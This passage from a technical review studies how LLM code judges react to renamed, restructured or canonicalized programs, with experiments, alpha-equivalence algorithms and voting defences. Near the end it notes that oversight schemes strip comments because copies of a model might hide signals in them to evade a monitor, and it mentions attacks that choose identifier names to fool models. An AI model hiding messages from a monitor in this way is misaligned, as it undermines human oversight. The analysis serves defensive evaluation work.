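Testing a model on a nearly equivalent pair can also show how it reached a correct answer on an equivalent one. Li and colleagues gave o3-mini two equivalent CUDA programs that multiply a matrix by a vector, and it correctly called them equivalent. One program uses two synchronisation commands, which make parallel threads wait for one another. The researchers then deleted each command in a separate test. Either deletion can corrupt the result, but o3-mini still called both pairs equivalent, so it can't have based its original answer on a proper check of the synchronisation. After a hint that synchronisation commands were missing, it corrected both answers and explained the fault accurately.

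Judges that see a program alone can do well on such edits. GPT-4-turbo, for example, rejected at least 88% of Crupi and colleagues' mutants. Those experiments used different programs and models, so we can't tell from comparing them which format is harder.

### What fine-tuning changed

Oza and colleagues fine-tuned the three smaller models on a mixture of edited and unedited pairs from other contest problems. The last column of the table uses unedited pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect human solution to the same problem, so the bugs are real. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

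| Model | Preserving edits to identical programs | Breaking edits to identical programs | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 98.0 → 96.5 | 30.5 → 82.7 | 43 → 46 |
| Mistral 7B | 98.0 → 87.5 | 0.2 → 77.0 | 25 → 60 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 99.5 → 91.4 | 0.0 → 89.0 | 0 → 42 |

The models became much better at detecting artificial bugs but somewhat worse at recognising harmless edits. Qwen hardly improved at detecting real bugs, so it seems to have learned what the benchmark's breaking edits look like.

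Fine-tuning improved Mistral's results on real bugs, but its accuracy on pairs of correct human solutions fell from 90% to 64%. Its discrimination (d′) on unedited solutions to the same problem barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, so on these pairs the training only made it answer "inequivalent" more often.

*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2026), the version published in July 2026, adds pairs written in different programming languages, on which the models did even worse. It again proposes fine-tuning as a remedy. The 2025 preprint acknowledges that the benefit may not extend to types of edit absent from the training data.

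### Predicting the output of an unrolled loop

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, showed nine models one Python program at a time and asked them to predict its output for a given input. The researchers renamed variables, mirrored comparisons, swapped `if` branches, turned `for` loops into `while` loops, or unrolled the last one or two iterations of a loop. They checked each edit by running the program's tests.

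The table gives results for four of the models on CRUXEval, the same 800 short functions as in the execution study discussed earlier. The last column is the score after unrolling divided by the original score.

| Model | Original | Renamed | Unrolled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.5% | 37.5% | 6.6% | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 59.6% | 64.9% | 16.1% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.0% | 87.0% | 23.0% | 0.27 |
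| Gemini 3 | 76.8% | 66.2% | 24.4% | 0.32 |

Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy didn't depend on the original names but fell sharply when the structure changed, which looks like a clear failure to recognise equivalence. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that the models generalise poorly to new structures.

The ratios suggest that scores fell because many of the programs couldn't be unrolled. All nine models kept between 25% and 32% of their original score, however strong or weak they were. The published scores are percentages of distinct programs in the benchmark, and a program without a suitable loop can't be unrolled. If those programs stayed in the total, even a perfect model would score no more than the share of programs that could be unrolled. On the study's other benchmark, LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 fell from nearly 100% to 29.0% and 29.6%, as we would expect if about 30% of the programs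 could be unrolled.

The execution study points the same way, since Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 still solved about 96% and 76% of its rewritten CRUXEval functions.

The scores after renaming may also be higher partly because each program had up to two edited variants, and a model that solved either one could get credit for the program. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 10.2% of the programs only after renaming, but its net gain was smaller, so it must have failed about 5% that it had solved with the original names.

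A fairer comparison would use only the programs that could be unrolled, with one variant of each. If accuracy still fell, the model would have failed to work out what some unrolled programs do on the given input. A judge with the same difficulty might reject a correct program, which would be an equivalence failure. Harder execution is therefore a possible cause of equivalence failure, not an alternative to it.

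If the model finds the unrolled version harder to execute, it may not understand unrolled loops, or it may make more slips when it has more text to trace. Asking it whether the two versions are equivalent would help distinguish these explanations, because it could answer by checking the loop's boundary without tracing any input. A judge might not trace an input either, so even a real drop in this task wouldn't necessarily mean that its verdicts would flip.

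### Length, token counts and control programs

Structural rewrites also change incidental features of the text. The unrolled `sum_even` has 13 lines instead of 6, and the variable `x` appears six times instead of three. It also has more tokens (the words, symbols and word fragments that a model reads) typical of code with indexes, such as `len` and square brackets. A judge might change its verdict because it scores long programs higher or this style lower, even if it interprets both versions correctly.

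Evidence on length is mixed. Unused functions made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient in Moon and colleagues' experiment, but Sun and colleagues found that length had no significant effect on o4-mini's answers once they allowed for difficulty and similarity. Each new experiment should therefore control for length.

Small edits can reorder tokens without adding or removing any. The condition in the original loop is `x % 2 == 0`. Reordering it as `0 == x % 2` keeps the behaviour the same, while `2 % x == 0` tests whether `x` divides 2, which makes the function return 3 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. If a judge accepts the first two conditions and rejects the third, neither length nor token counts can explain the difference.

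Unrolling a loop changes the token count, but the experimenter can also break the unrolled version. Changing `== 0` to `== 1` in both of its conditions gives an incorrect program of the same length and style. A judge that accepts the correct version and rejects this one can follow unrolled loops to some extent. If it rejects both, the cause may be the style or an inability to follow the code.

The experimenter can separate those two explanations by padding the original loop to 13 lines with harmless statements such as `total += 0`. If the judge rejects the padded loop too, length or clutter is probably enough to cause the flip. Padding itself looks odd, so it is safer to try more than one kind.

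As another check, an experimenter can run the rewrite in reverse by shortening programs that were originally written in the long form. A judge that favours length should become stricter after shortening and more lenient after lengthening. A judge that struggles with unrolled loops should accept more correct programs and reject more incorrect ones after shortening.

CETBench has something close to a matched control, because each edit that preserves behaviour has a counterpart of similar size that changes it. EquiBench has one in its dead-code category, where equivalent and inequivalent pairs both involve removing code. Its CUDA pairs have no such control, because the inequivalent programs perform different computations and may also differ in length, topic and names.

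## Checking alpha-equivalence by algorithm

When a judge changes its verdict after a renaming, the renaming may have broken the program. An algorithm can rule this out by checking that the two programs are alpha-equivalent. It works on syntax trees, so spacing and layout don't affect the result.

### Comparing two terms

Apinis and Ahman give a procedure for deciding alpha-equivalence in the lambda calculus. It goes through both terms together and keeps a list of bound names for each, both initially empty.

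- If both terms are functions, add each parameter to the end of its own list and compare the bodies.
- If both are calls, compare the functions they call, then the arguments.
- If both are variables, look at the last name in each list. If both variables match, they have the same binding position and the comparison succeeds. If only one matches, it fails. If neither does, drop the last name from both lists and look again.
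- If the lists run out, both variables are free and must have the same name.
- If the terms are of different kinds, the comparison fails.

Here is the procedure applied to two pairs from their paper.

| Step | `(λq. z) y` and `(λw. z) y` | `(λz. z) y` and `(λq. z) y` |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the functions | the lists are [q] and [w] | the lists are [z] and [q] |
| Compare the bodies, `z` and `z` | neither matches, so drop q and w; `z` is free in both | `z` matches on the left only |
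| Compare the arguments, `y` and `y` | free in both, same name | not reached |
| Result | alpha-equivalent | not alpha-equivalent |

The second pair fails because renaming `q` to `z` captures the free `z`.

Searching from the end of the list also handles names that a program binds twice. In `λx. x (λx. y x)`, the last `x` belongs to the inner function, so the term is alpha-equivalent to `λa. a (λb. y b)` but not to `λa. a (λb. y a)`.

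Apinis and Ahman used the Rocq Prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the procedure succeeds exactly when two terms are alpha-equivalent. The proof covers only lambda terms, so it doesn't guarantee that a version for Python is correct.

### De Bruijn indices

Another method removes the bound names and compares what is left. It replaces each use of a bound variable with a de Bruijn index, which is the number of other functions that begin between the variable's binder and that use. Free variables keep their names.

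| Term | De Bruijn form |
|---|---|
| `λx. λy. y` | `λ λ 0` |
| `λa. λb. b` | `λ λ 0` |
| `λx. λy. x` | `λ λ 1` |
| `(λq. z) y` | `(λ z) y` |
| `(λz. z) y` | `(λ 0) y` |

Two terms are alpha-equivalent if their de Bruijn forms are identical. *Is α-conversion easy?* (Cherevichenko, 2013) uses this as the definition. In the paper's example, `λy. x y` and `λz. x z` both become `λ x 0`, leaving out a marker that the paper's notation adds to `x`.

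This method is convenient for comparing many programs because each needs converting only once, but the conversion could contain a mistake. Apinis and Ahman formalised both approaches and concluded that neither is always shorter, because conversion makes the final comparison trivial but proving things about the conversion takes work. An experimenter could implement both and investigate any pair of programs for which the results differ.

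### Finding the bound names in Python

A Python function can bind several names, so a distance alone doesn't identify a variable. We can instead list each function's local names in the order in which it first binds them. For the original `sum_even` and the version with neutral names, the lists are:

| Position | Original | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `numbers` | `v0` |
| 1 | `total` | `v1` |
| 2 | `x` | `v2` |

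The checker then compares the two syntax trees. The variables in `total += x` and `v1 += v2` have positions 1 and 2 in both programs. Every other variable, operator and constant also matches, so the pair passes. The restructured version with its parameter renamed to `sum` fails because the name of the function it calls is free in one program and has position 0 in the other.

The checker has to read a whole function before it can classify any name in it. The Python documentation's *Execution model* lists the constructs that bind a name, including parameters, assignments, loop headers, imports and nested definitions. A name that a function binds anywhere is normally local throughout that function, even on earlier lines. This can break a renaming that looks harmless:

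```python
def average(numbers):
    n = len(numbers)
    return sum(numbers) / n
```

If `n` is renamed to `len`, the first line of the body becomes `len = len(numbers)`. A checker that reads the right-hand side first could mistake that `len` for the built-in function. Python treats both as the local variable and stops with an error because that variable has no value yet.

Nested functions can use the variables of the function around them, so a renaming has to apply inside nested functions too. Class bodies are an exception because a variable defined in a class body isn't visible by its bare name inside the class's methods. A checker that adds each new scope to the end of its list of scopes would match such names wrongly.

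According to the Python documentation's *symtable* page, the compiler works out the scope of every identifier before it generates bytecode, and the `symtable` module gives access to the result. A checker can use this module instead of reimplementing all the scoping rules.

Matching free variables by name certifies two programs as equivalent only if both run in the same environment, because Python looks up free variables when the code runs. For example, a function that prints a global `i` prints 42 if the program sets `i` to 42 before the call, even if `i` was 10 when the function was defined.

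### Names that other code relies on

Renaming a parameter breaks any call that passes it by name, such as `sum_even(numbers=[1, 2])`. *PEP 570* (Hastings, Galindo Salgado and colleagues, 2018), the proposal that added positional-only parameters to Python, gives an example in which a subclass renames a method's parameter from `arg` to `other_arg`. The program then fails at runtime in a separate function that calls the method with `arg=12`.

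In `def sum_even(numbers, /)`, the slash means that callers can pass `numbers` only by position, so renaming the parameter doesn't break their calls.

Another example from the proposal can be turned into a pair that passes the check but behaves differently:

```python
def foo(name, **kwds):
    return 'name' in kwds
```

Here `kwds` collects any extra arguments the caller passes by name. The call `foo(1, name=2)` raises an error because `name` receives two values, but it returns `True` if we rename the parameter to `label`. The two functions are internally alpha-equivalent, but the parameter name affects which calls they accept.

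Attributes are harder still, because the syntax tree doesn't show which class defined them. In `numbers.append(3)`, `append` belongs to whatever object `numbers` holds. The safest rule is to leave attribute and method names unchanged.

Python Minifier, a tool for shortening programs, leaves global names unchanged by default because other files may import them (*Rename Globals* page). Names in class bodies and most parameters of lambda functions, which are Python's unnamed functions, also stay unchanged (*Rename Locals* page).

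| Name | Safe to rename? |
|---|---|
| Local variable | yes, along with its uses in nested functions |
| Positional-only parameter | yes |
| Ordinary parameter | only if no caller passes it by name |
| Global variable, function or class | only if we can see all the code that uses it |
| Function name that the task prescribes | no |
| Attribute or method | no |
| Built-in or library function | no |

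A "yes" in this table holds only if the new name does not already occur in the program and the program does not look up variables by name while it runs.

### Names inside strings

Python's `eval` function runs a string as code, and that string may contain variable names. If a function contains `eval("total + 1")`, renaming `total` everywhere except in the string breaks the function. According to a reply in Python Minifier's issue tracker on GitHub, a renaming tool can't generally fix the string, because it can't determine in advance what the string will be.

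Python Minifier doesn't rename anything in a file that uses `eval`, `exec`, `locals`, `globals` or `vars`. In *better detection for whether or not it is safe to minify*, the user kotnen (2023) suggested also checking for `getattr`, `setattr`, `dir` and `compile`, but warned that even this wouldn't prevent every problem. For a script that renames only local variables, `getattr` and `setattr` matter less because they act on attributes. But `dir()` returns the names of local variables, so renaming them would change the output of a program that prints the result.

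The rule also excludes some harmless programs. For example, a program that reads a number with `eval(input())` normally still works after its variables are renamed. This seems acceptable for a test set, where leaving out a usable program is less harmful than including a broken one.

### Certifying a test pair

One use of the check is to certify that two programs in an experiment are equivalent, so that we can't blame a verdict flip on a faulty edit. A cautious procedure would be:

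1. Parse the original and exclude it if it looks up names from strings.
2. Choose new names that are all different and don't occur anywhere in the program, and rename only what the table allows.
3. Run the alpha-equivalence check on the two programs.
4. Compile both and run the available tests on both.

The second step should already prevent collisions and capture, but the check can find mistakes in the renaming script. Miceli-Barone and colleagues instead define renaming as a permutation of all valid identifiers, so two variables can never end up with the same name. But a permutation may also rename functions defined outside the fragment, such as `len`, and the fragment then usually keeps its behaviour only if an extra line swaps those functions too.

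The last step catches different errors. Compiling finds some incomplete renamings, such as when a nested function declares `nonlocal total` but the script has renamed `total` in the outer function, which Python reports as a syntax error. The version of `sum_even` whose parameter is called `sum` compiles but fails when it runs, so only tests catch it. Tests can also reveal an overlooked `eval` or a call that passes a renamed parameter by name, if they run the affected line.

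Comparing the syntax trees with all names removed is not enough. Face/Off checked that only the names had changed. On its own, a check like this would accept the `sum` version, whose tree has the same shape as the original's.

Python's syntax trees don't contain comments, so we can certify that changing comments left a program equivalent by checking that the two trees are identical. This works for a comment like "correct code" at the top of a program, but not for docstrings, the descriptions inside functions, because they are strings that a program can read while it runs.

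If a pair passes all four steps and the judge still gives the two programs different verdicts, the judge has made an error, possibly from run-to-run noise. The exception is a program that looks up names in a way that both the exclusion rules and the tests missed.

A failed check doesn't show that two programs behave differently, because the check rejects the correct, restructured version as well as the near-miss. An experiment on restructured programs therefore needs other evidence of equivalence, such as tests or a proof.

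### Measuring the spread over many renamings

The check can also certify many renamings of the same program, so an evaluator can measure how much the judge's results vary across them. A single renaming is less informative because it may happen to use names that the judge handles well.

In *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, Işık, Cinbis and Gol (2025) introduce alpha-covariance, which measures whether renaming the symbols in a model's input changes its answer only by the same renaming. They tested models on formulas about how true-or-false statements change over time, asking for a sequence of events that satisfies each formula. For "a now and b next", a correct answer is "a, then b". If we swap the names in the formula, the answer should become "b, then a", which turns back into "a, then b" when we undo the swap.

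To calculate alpha-covariance, we give the model every renamed version of a formula, undo the renaming in each answer, and count the different answers that remain:

alpha-covariance = 1 − (|U| − 1) / (|P| − 1)

Here |P| is the number of renamed versions and |U| is the number of different answers. If six versions produce three different answers, the alpha-covariance is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Alpha-covariance is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they are all different.

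The table gives their results for formulas with five names, which have 120 possible renamings. In the biased training data, the names always first appeared in the same order in the answers. We calculated the last column from the published averages.

| Model | Training data | Correct answers | Alpha-covariance | Different answers out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | ordinary | 98.2% | 91.8% | 11 |
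| Small transformer | biased | 34.1% | 40.9% | 71 |
| Small transformer | biased, with random renaming | 98.0% | 98.9% | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | general text | 24.3% | 62.3% | 46 |

Random renaming during training removed almost all of the sensitivity to names. A model designed to treat names as interchangeable did about as well. Llama, a small 2024 model, had a consistency score of 62.3%, which means it gave about 46 different answers to the same formula. Not all of this variation is error, because a formula can have several correct answers.

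### Adapting the measure to verdicts

A verdict contains no variable names, so there is no renaming to undo. But it has only two possible values, which makes the original formula almost useless. If a judge accepts 19 of 20 renamings, |U| is 2 and the alpha-covariance is 1 − 1/19 ≈ 0.95. A judge that accepts 10 of the 20 gets the same score. With 200 renamings, any judge that changes its verdict even once scores 0.995.

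We therefore suggest a different measure, which is our own adaptation and not part of the paper. Take two of the renamings at random and ask how likely it is that their verdicts differ. If the judge accepts a of n renamings, this disagreement is:

D = 2a(n − a) / (n(n − 1))

| Accepted out of 20 | Alpha-covariance | Disagreement D |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
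| 10 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

Some of this disagreement is noise. We can estimate how much by running the judge twice on every renaming and counting how often its two verdicts on the same text differ. Suppose it accepts 14 of 20 renamings on the first run and gives a different verdict on 2 of the 20 on the second. Verdicts on two different renamings then differ 44% of the time and verdicts on identical text 10% of the time, so the names account for the remaining 34 percentage points. If names made no difference, the two rates would be the same apart from sampling error. Twenty renamings of one program give only a rough estimate, so an experiment should average over many programs.

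Rerunning the judge on every renamed version of a program is better than rerunning it only on the original. New names can move a program closer to the judge's cutoff, where verdicts are noisier, and the noise measured on the original would then underestimate the noise on the renamed version.

The result also depends on which names we sample. With a pool of 100 names, the three local names in `sum_even` can be renamed in 970,200 ways. A judge that is consistent across labels like `v1` may still vary across real words. Işık and colleagues point out that names like `electricity_bill` and `water_bill` may be interchangeable in the code but mean different things to a reader. We therefore need to measure consistency separately for each kind of name.

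A low D is not always a good sign. D is 0 for a judge that rejects everything, and also for one that accepts the original program but rejects all 20 neutral versions, because in both cases the verdicts on the neutral versions agree. The verdict on the original and the acceptance rate therefore need to appear next to D, along with the same figures for a near-miss.

### Causes that remain after certification

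Certification shows that the programs are alpha-equivalent, but it doesn't explain a judge's verdict on them. If a judge repeatedly rejects the certified version with `odd_total`, the cause may be the name or an error in tracking the running total.

A large D leaves the same uncertainty. A judge that confuses `v1` with `v2` under some renamings can accept the same share of renamings as a judge that is biased against certain words, which would give both the same D.

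## Rewriting programs into one standard form before judging

Canonicalization rewrites every program in an equivalence class into one standard form. An algorithm can do this for programs that differ only in their names. If a developer runs it before judging, the judge receives the same text for the original `sum_even`, the neutral version and the one with `odd_total`. Its verdicts on them can then differ only through run-to-run noise, though they can all still be wrong.

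### Four layers

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, used a rule-based normalizer (a program that does this rewriting) whose work falls into four layers. To show all of them, here is the misleading version of `sum_even` with some documentation, type annotations and a pair of unnecessary parentheses:

```python
def sum_even(numbers: list[int]) -> int:
    """Return the sum of the even numbers."""
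    odd_total = 0  # correct code
    for x in numbers:
        if (x % 2) == 0:
            odd_total += x
    return odd_total
```

The first layer deletes comments and docstrings:

```python
def sum_even(numbers: list[int]) -> int:
    odd_total = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if (x % 2) == 0:
            odd_total += x
    return odd_total
```

The second removes type annotations, which changes only the first line:

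```python
def sum_even(numbers):
```

The third renames parameters and local variables in order of appearance:

```python
def sum_even(v0):
    v1 = 0
    for v2 in v0:
        if (v2 % 2) == 0:
            v1 += v2
    return v1
```

The fourth prints the program again from its syntax tree, which standardises the layout and drops the parentheses:

```python
def sum_even(v0):
    v1 = 0
    for v2 in v0:
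        if v2 % 2 == 0:
            v1 += v2
    return v1
```

This is the neutral version, character for character. The original becomes the same text at the third layer.

| Version | After the four layers |
|---|---|
| Original | the standard text above |
| Neutral names | the standard text above |
| Misleading names | the standard text above |
| Restructured | one line, `return sum(v1 for v1 in v0 if v1 % 2 == 0)` |
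| Near-miss | the standard text with `== 1` instead of `== 0` |

The near-miss has to stay different, because a normalizer that merged it with the others would hide the bug from the judge.

The normalizer keeps the names of top-level functions and classes, imported and built-in names, attributes and strings. The judge can therefore still rely on the name `sum_even`.

Deleting text can also break a program. For example, a Python dataclass gets its fields from the annotations in the class, so removing them breaks the class.

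### Simplifying the structure

An optional fifth layer applies rules that simplify the code itself. Crupi and colleagues' operator for reordering conditions produced a version of `sum_even` with an empty branch for odd numbers and the addition under `else`. A rule that negates the condition and drops the empty branch restores the loop above. Another rule could delete statements like `v1 += 0`.

Each rule is safe only under certain conditions. Adding 0 leaves an integer unchanged but raises an error if the variable holds a string. A rule that turns summing loops into calls to `sum` would give the restructured version the same form as the others, but it could change results for floating-point numbers. The annotation `list[int]` indicates that the list holds integers, so it makes sense to apply structural rules before deleting annotations.

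Without such rules, equivalent programs often keep different standard forms. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) had Gemini models write 50 candidate programs for each of 164 problems and chose one candidate by vote. One method renamed the variables, removed docstrings and grouped candidates with the same syntax tree. In the three configurations tested, it chose a correct program for 90.9% to 95.7% of the problems. The best method based on running the candidates scored 1.8 to 3.1 points higher. They attribute the difference to correct programs that compute the same thing in different ways and so end up in separate groups.

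That difference is only three to five problems. The comparison with the baseline is more informative, because taking the first candidate without a syntax error did at least as well as grouping candidates by syntax tree in all three configurations.

More rewrite rules would give more equivalent programs the same text, but no set of rules can do this for all equivalent programs and no others. If an algorithm could, we could decide whether any two programs behave the same by comparing their rewritten texts, which Rice's theorem rules out. We can define a complete standard form, such as the shortest equivalent program with ties broken alphabetically, but no algorithm can find it for every program. A practical normalizer should therefore merge two programs only when it can establish that they are equivalent.

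### What normalization removed in *Style, Not Self*

Barkhordar and Thapa tested whether language models recognise their own code, which might lead them to favour it as judges. They had twelve models solve 257 short Python problems from MBPP. They then had models pick their own solution from a pair, say which of two solutions a named model wrote, or choose the better one. None of these tasks required a verdict on a single program, so the results show which features of code influence a model, but not how often its verdicts flip.

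Normalization left the share of solutions that passed their tests (Pass@1) unchanged for all five main models. It also made the solutions much shorter. GPT-5's average length fell from 18.2 lines to 10.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 19.6 to 8.4.

The researchers repeated twelve of the attribution tests on normalized code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them, where chance is 50%. The last column shows the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on short sequences of characters to tell the same two models apart.

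| Task | Original code | Normalized code | Classifier, normalized code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 picks its own solution over Grok 4 Fast's | 81.9 | 45.2 | 93.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 picks its own over GPT-5's | 30.5 | 56.5 | 93.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 picks its own over GPT-5's | 31.5 | 35.3 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex tells Gemini 2.5 Flash's from GPT-5's | 76.2 | 57.8 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex tells Claude Opus 4.6's from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's | 7.8 | 39.2 | 80.4 |

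A score of 7.8% means the model could distinguish the two styles but mislabelled them. It tended to attribute documented code to Claude, although Opus rarely wrote docstrings for these problems.

On normalized code, ten of the twelve results did not differ significantly from chance. These tests could have missed moderate effects, because the confidence intervals extend up to 14 points from 50%. The other two results followed a difference in length that normalization had not removed. Claude Haiku picked the longer solution in 64.5% of its pairs with GPT-5, but its own solution was longer in only 16%. GPT-5.3-Codex similarly tended to attribute the longer solution to Opus.

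The classifier still separated most of the normalized pairs well above chance, so plenty of stylistic information survived in the structure of the code. The models did not use this information when asked directly, but the experiment can't rule out that a judge of correctness would respond to it.

Claude Haiku was also the only model with a clear preference for its own code. It chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's in 75.2% of pairs, whereas Gemini, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's in 63.4%. Although the prompt told the models to put correctness first and ignore comments and docstrings, Claude chose the solution with a docstring 84% of the time when only one of the two had one. On normalized code, Claude chose its own solution in 47.8% of pairs and Gemini chose Claude's in 48.9%, so the preference disappeared.

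This comparison is partly between different sets of pairs. After normalization, the two programs were identical in 72 of the Claude–DeepSeek pairs, and the researchers rightly excluded these because nobody could tell the solutions apart. The figures for the original code still include nearly all of those pairs. The comparison would have been cleaner if both sets of figures had used only the pairs that still differed after normalization.

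The normalizer removed docstrings, names and annotations all at once, so we can't tell which of them influenced the models. Testing the models after each normalization step would show this.

### Two bugs in the normalizer

The first normalizer did not rename the parameters of lambda functions or the names of nested functions. A later version broke imports inside function bodies. After each fix, Barkhordar and Thapa reran every judgment whose code had changed, 309 of 4,111 the first time and 58 of 5,396 the second.

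The second bug would have been worse for a study of correctness. A missed name only leaves some incidental text in place, but a broken import makes a correct program incorrect, so a judge is right to reject it. Imports are easy to get wrong because `import math` inside a function makes `math` a local name. If the normalizer renames the later uses but not the import, the program fails when it runs.

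To catch the first kind of bug, we can normalize a program and a renamed copy of it and check that the results are identical. Running the original tests on the normalized programs can catch the second kind.

### Why guaranteed agreement is not understanding

A judge that receives C(P), the standard form of program P, gives the verdict J(t, C(P)). If P′ is a renamed copy of P, then C(P) and C(P′) are the same text, so the two verdicts agree apart from noise. This holds for any judge, even one that accepts every program with an even number of characters.

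Suppose a judge flips on 12 of 100 renamed pairs before canonicalization and on 2 afterwards. The 2 remaining flips are noise, because the judge read the same text twice. The other 10 or so probably came from the renaming. Canonicalization removes them whether the judge had lost track of variables or the names had influenced it directly, so the drop doesn't show which was the cause.

Accuracy is more informative, provided the test set includes incorrect programs and near-misses. If the judge is better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones after canonicalization, the removed text was probably misleading it. If it does worse, it either needed that text or has trouble reading the standard form. If only its leniency changes, the cause is still unclear, as it was in the signal detection analysis.

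### Trying a second set of names

The names `v0`, `v1` and `v2` are arbitrary, so if a judge's verdict depends on what the program does, replacing them with other meaningless names should not change the verdict.

```python
def sum_even(k4):
    m7 = 0
    for q2 in k4:
        if q2 % 2 == 0:
            m7 += q2
    return m7
```

In such a test, the judge would evaluate each standard form twice with the same names to measure the noise, then at least once with the second set of names. If the verdicts differ more often between the two sets of names than between repeats, the judge is still sensitive to names. Canonicalization would then have made its verdicts consistent by holding constant an arbitrary choice that affects them. If the verdicts don't change and the judge also rejects the near-misses, that is good evidence that it can follow the programs without help from the names.

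The choice of standard names in the second set may affect how lenient the judge is. In Moon and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash was stricter than usual with one-character random names and more lenient with long ones. The simplest control is to shuffle the standard names, so that the parameter is `v2`, the total `v0` and the loop variable `v1`. This changes only which variable has which name and keeps the names' length and appearance the same.

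Barkhordar and Thapa used only one set of standard names. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CLARC*, used two, but they tested models that search for C and C++ functions by description, not judges. One set consisted of placeholders such as `func_a` and `var_b`, which still show what kind of thing each name refers to, while the other consisted of random names that don't show this. Search results got much worse when the researchers replaced the original names. But these models only measure how well a text matches a description, so we can't infer from this result what a judge would do.

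### What gets lost

Models differ in how much accuracy they lose without useful names. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, renaming barely affected Gemini 3 Pro but lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B, a small model trained on a larger one's reasoning, by 6.6 points. On TF-Bench, He and colleagues found that o3, the most robust of the leading models, kept only 64% of its accuracy after they replaced the names, though the kind of normalizer described here would keep many of those names.

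Names in code can both help and mislead models. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) tested whether models could find implementations of known algorithms. With random names, the share of implementations they found fell by 4 to 5 percentage points, but a larger share of what they reported was right. Shen and colleagues likewise caution that Face/Off doesn't show that hiding names is always a good safeguard.

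The standard form can also be unfamiliar to the judge, since few people write whole programs with variables called `v0` to `v9`.

If a judge compares programs, the developer has to normalize all of them. *SACL* (2025) tested this with search models. One model ranked the right program 87th on average when every program in the collection was fully normalized, but 288th when only the right program was normalized and the others kept their documentation.

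Canonicalization hides false comments too. Suppose a comment above a function that deletes accounts says the caller has already checked the user's permissions, but no such check exists. Deleting the comment may help the judge notice the missing check. But a reviewer would also want to know about the comment, because it will mislead the next programmer and someone may have written it to get the code accepted.

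Barkhordar and Thapa mention that some schemes for supervising untrusted AI systems strip comments from code before another model checks it, because two copies of the same model might use comments to exchange hidden signals. This prevents signalling through comments, but it also discards any evidence of deception in them. One solution is to judge correctness on the standard form and separately ask a reviewer whether the names and comments in the original describe the code accurately.

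### Voting over several renamings

A developer can make several randomly renamed copies of a program instead of choosing one set of names, have the judge assess each copy, and take the majority verdict. *Bridging Pre-trained Models and Downstream Tasks for Source Code Understanding* (2021) applied this idea before LLM judges existed, combining a model's predictions over several transformed copies of each test program.

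If the local names in every copy are replaced with random ones from the same pool, two alpha-equivalent programs produce the same distribution of copies. The judge then accepts a copy of either program with the same probability p, and the majority verdicts differ only by chance. This avoids relying on a single arbitrary set of names, but voting also makes the judge's more likely verdict more consistent, even when that verdict is wrong. For a correct program, a vote over nine copies raises the acceptance rate from 70% to 90% if p = 0.7, but lowers it from 40% to 27% if p = 0.4.

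*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests voting against attackers who pick names to fool a model. Its main results are for CodeBERT, a small model fine-tuned to detect defects, so they don't show how well voting works with an LLM judge. The method makes 100 copies of a program and, in each copy, inserts, replaces or deletes characters in a randomly chosen 90% of the identifiers.

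Voting reduced the attacks' average success rate from 42.43% to 9.74%. Using 1,000 copies instead of 100 made no further difference. But voting did not make CodeBERT more accurate on ordinary programs, where its accuracy was about 62% with or without it.

Han and colleagues also calculate that an attacker could change an average of 1.63 out of 6.55 identifiers without affecting the vote. They reason that an attacker can influence only the copies where a changed name remains visible. If 90% of all copies give the right answer and a changed name is visible in 30% of all copies, at least 60% still give the right answer.

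The proof assumes that each copy hides the selected names completely, but the method edits only some of their characters. For example, it turns `env` into `enQv`, so part of an attacker's name can survive. The figure of 1.63 is therefore better treated as an estimate than as a guarantee.

Voting is also expensive, since each copy requires another judgment. Canonicalization needs only one.

### The Symbol-Invariant Transformer

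A third approach changes the model instead of its input. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) modified the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, so that its output can't depend on which variable has which name.

An ordinary transformer turns each word or symbol into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Since `total` and `odd_total` have different embeddings, the model can treat them differently. In earlier work, Işık and colleagues gave every variable the same learned embedding plus a random part to tell the variables apart. This reduced sensitivity to names but didn't eliminate it, because different random numbers could still lead to different answers.

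The new design has no random part. It processes the input in parallel streams, one for each variable. Each stream marks its own variable as "this variable" and all the others as "another variable". For the line `total += x`, the three streams of `sum_even` would contain:

| Stream | First symbol | Second symbol | Third symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| for `numbers` | another variable | `+=` | another variable |
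| for `total` | this variable | `+=` | another variable |
| for `x` | another variable | `+=` | this variable |

The names themselves appear nowhere in the streams. If we rename `total` to `odd_total`, every entry stays the same.

All the streams use the same learned weights. To relate the variables to one another, the model also averages the streams into a combined view. At each variable's position, it replaces the average with the result from that variable's own stream, and then every stream can draw on the combined view. Removing this step reduced accuracy on logical formulas from 95.05% to 72.35%.

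To produce an answer, the model averages the streams' scores for ordinary symbols and takes each variable's score from its own stream. The theorem says that for any input x and any renaming f of the variables,

M(f(x)) = f(M(x))

where M(x) is the model's output. If we rename the variables in the input, the output is the same except for the same renaming.

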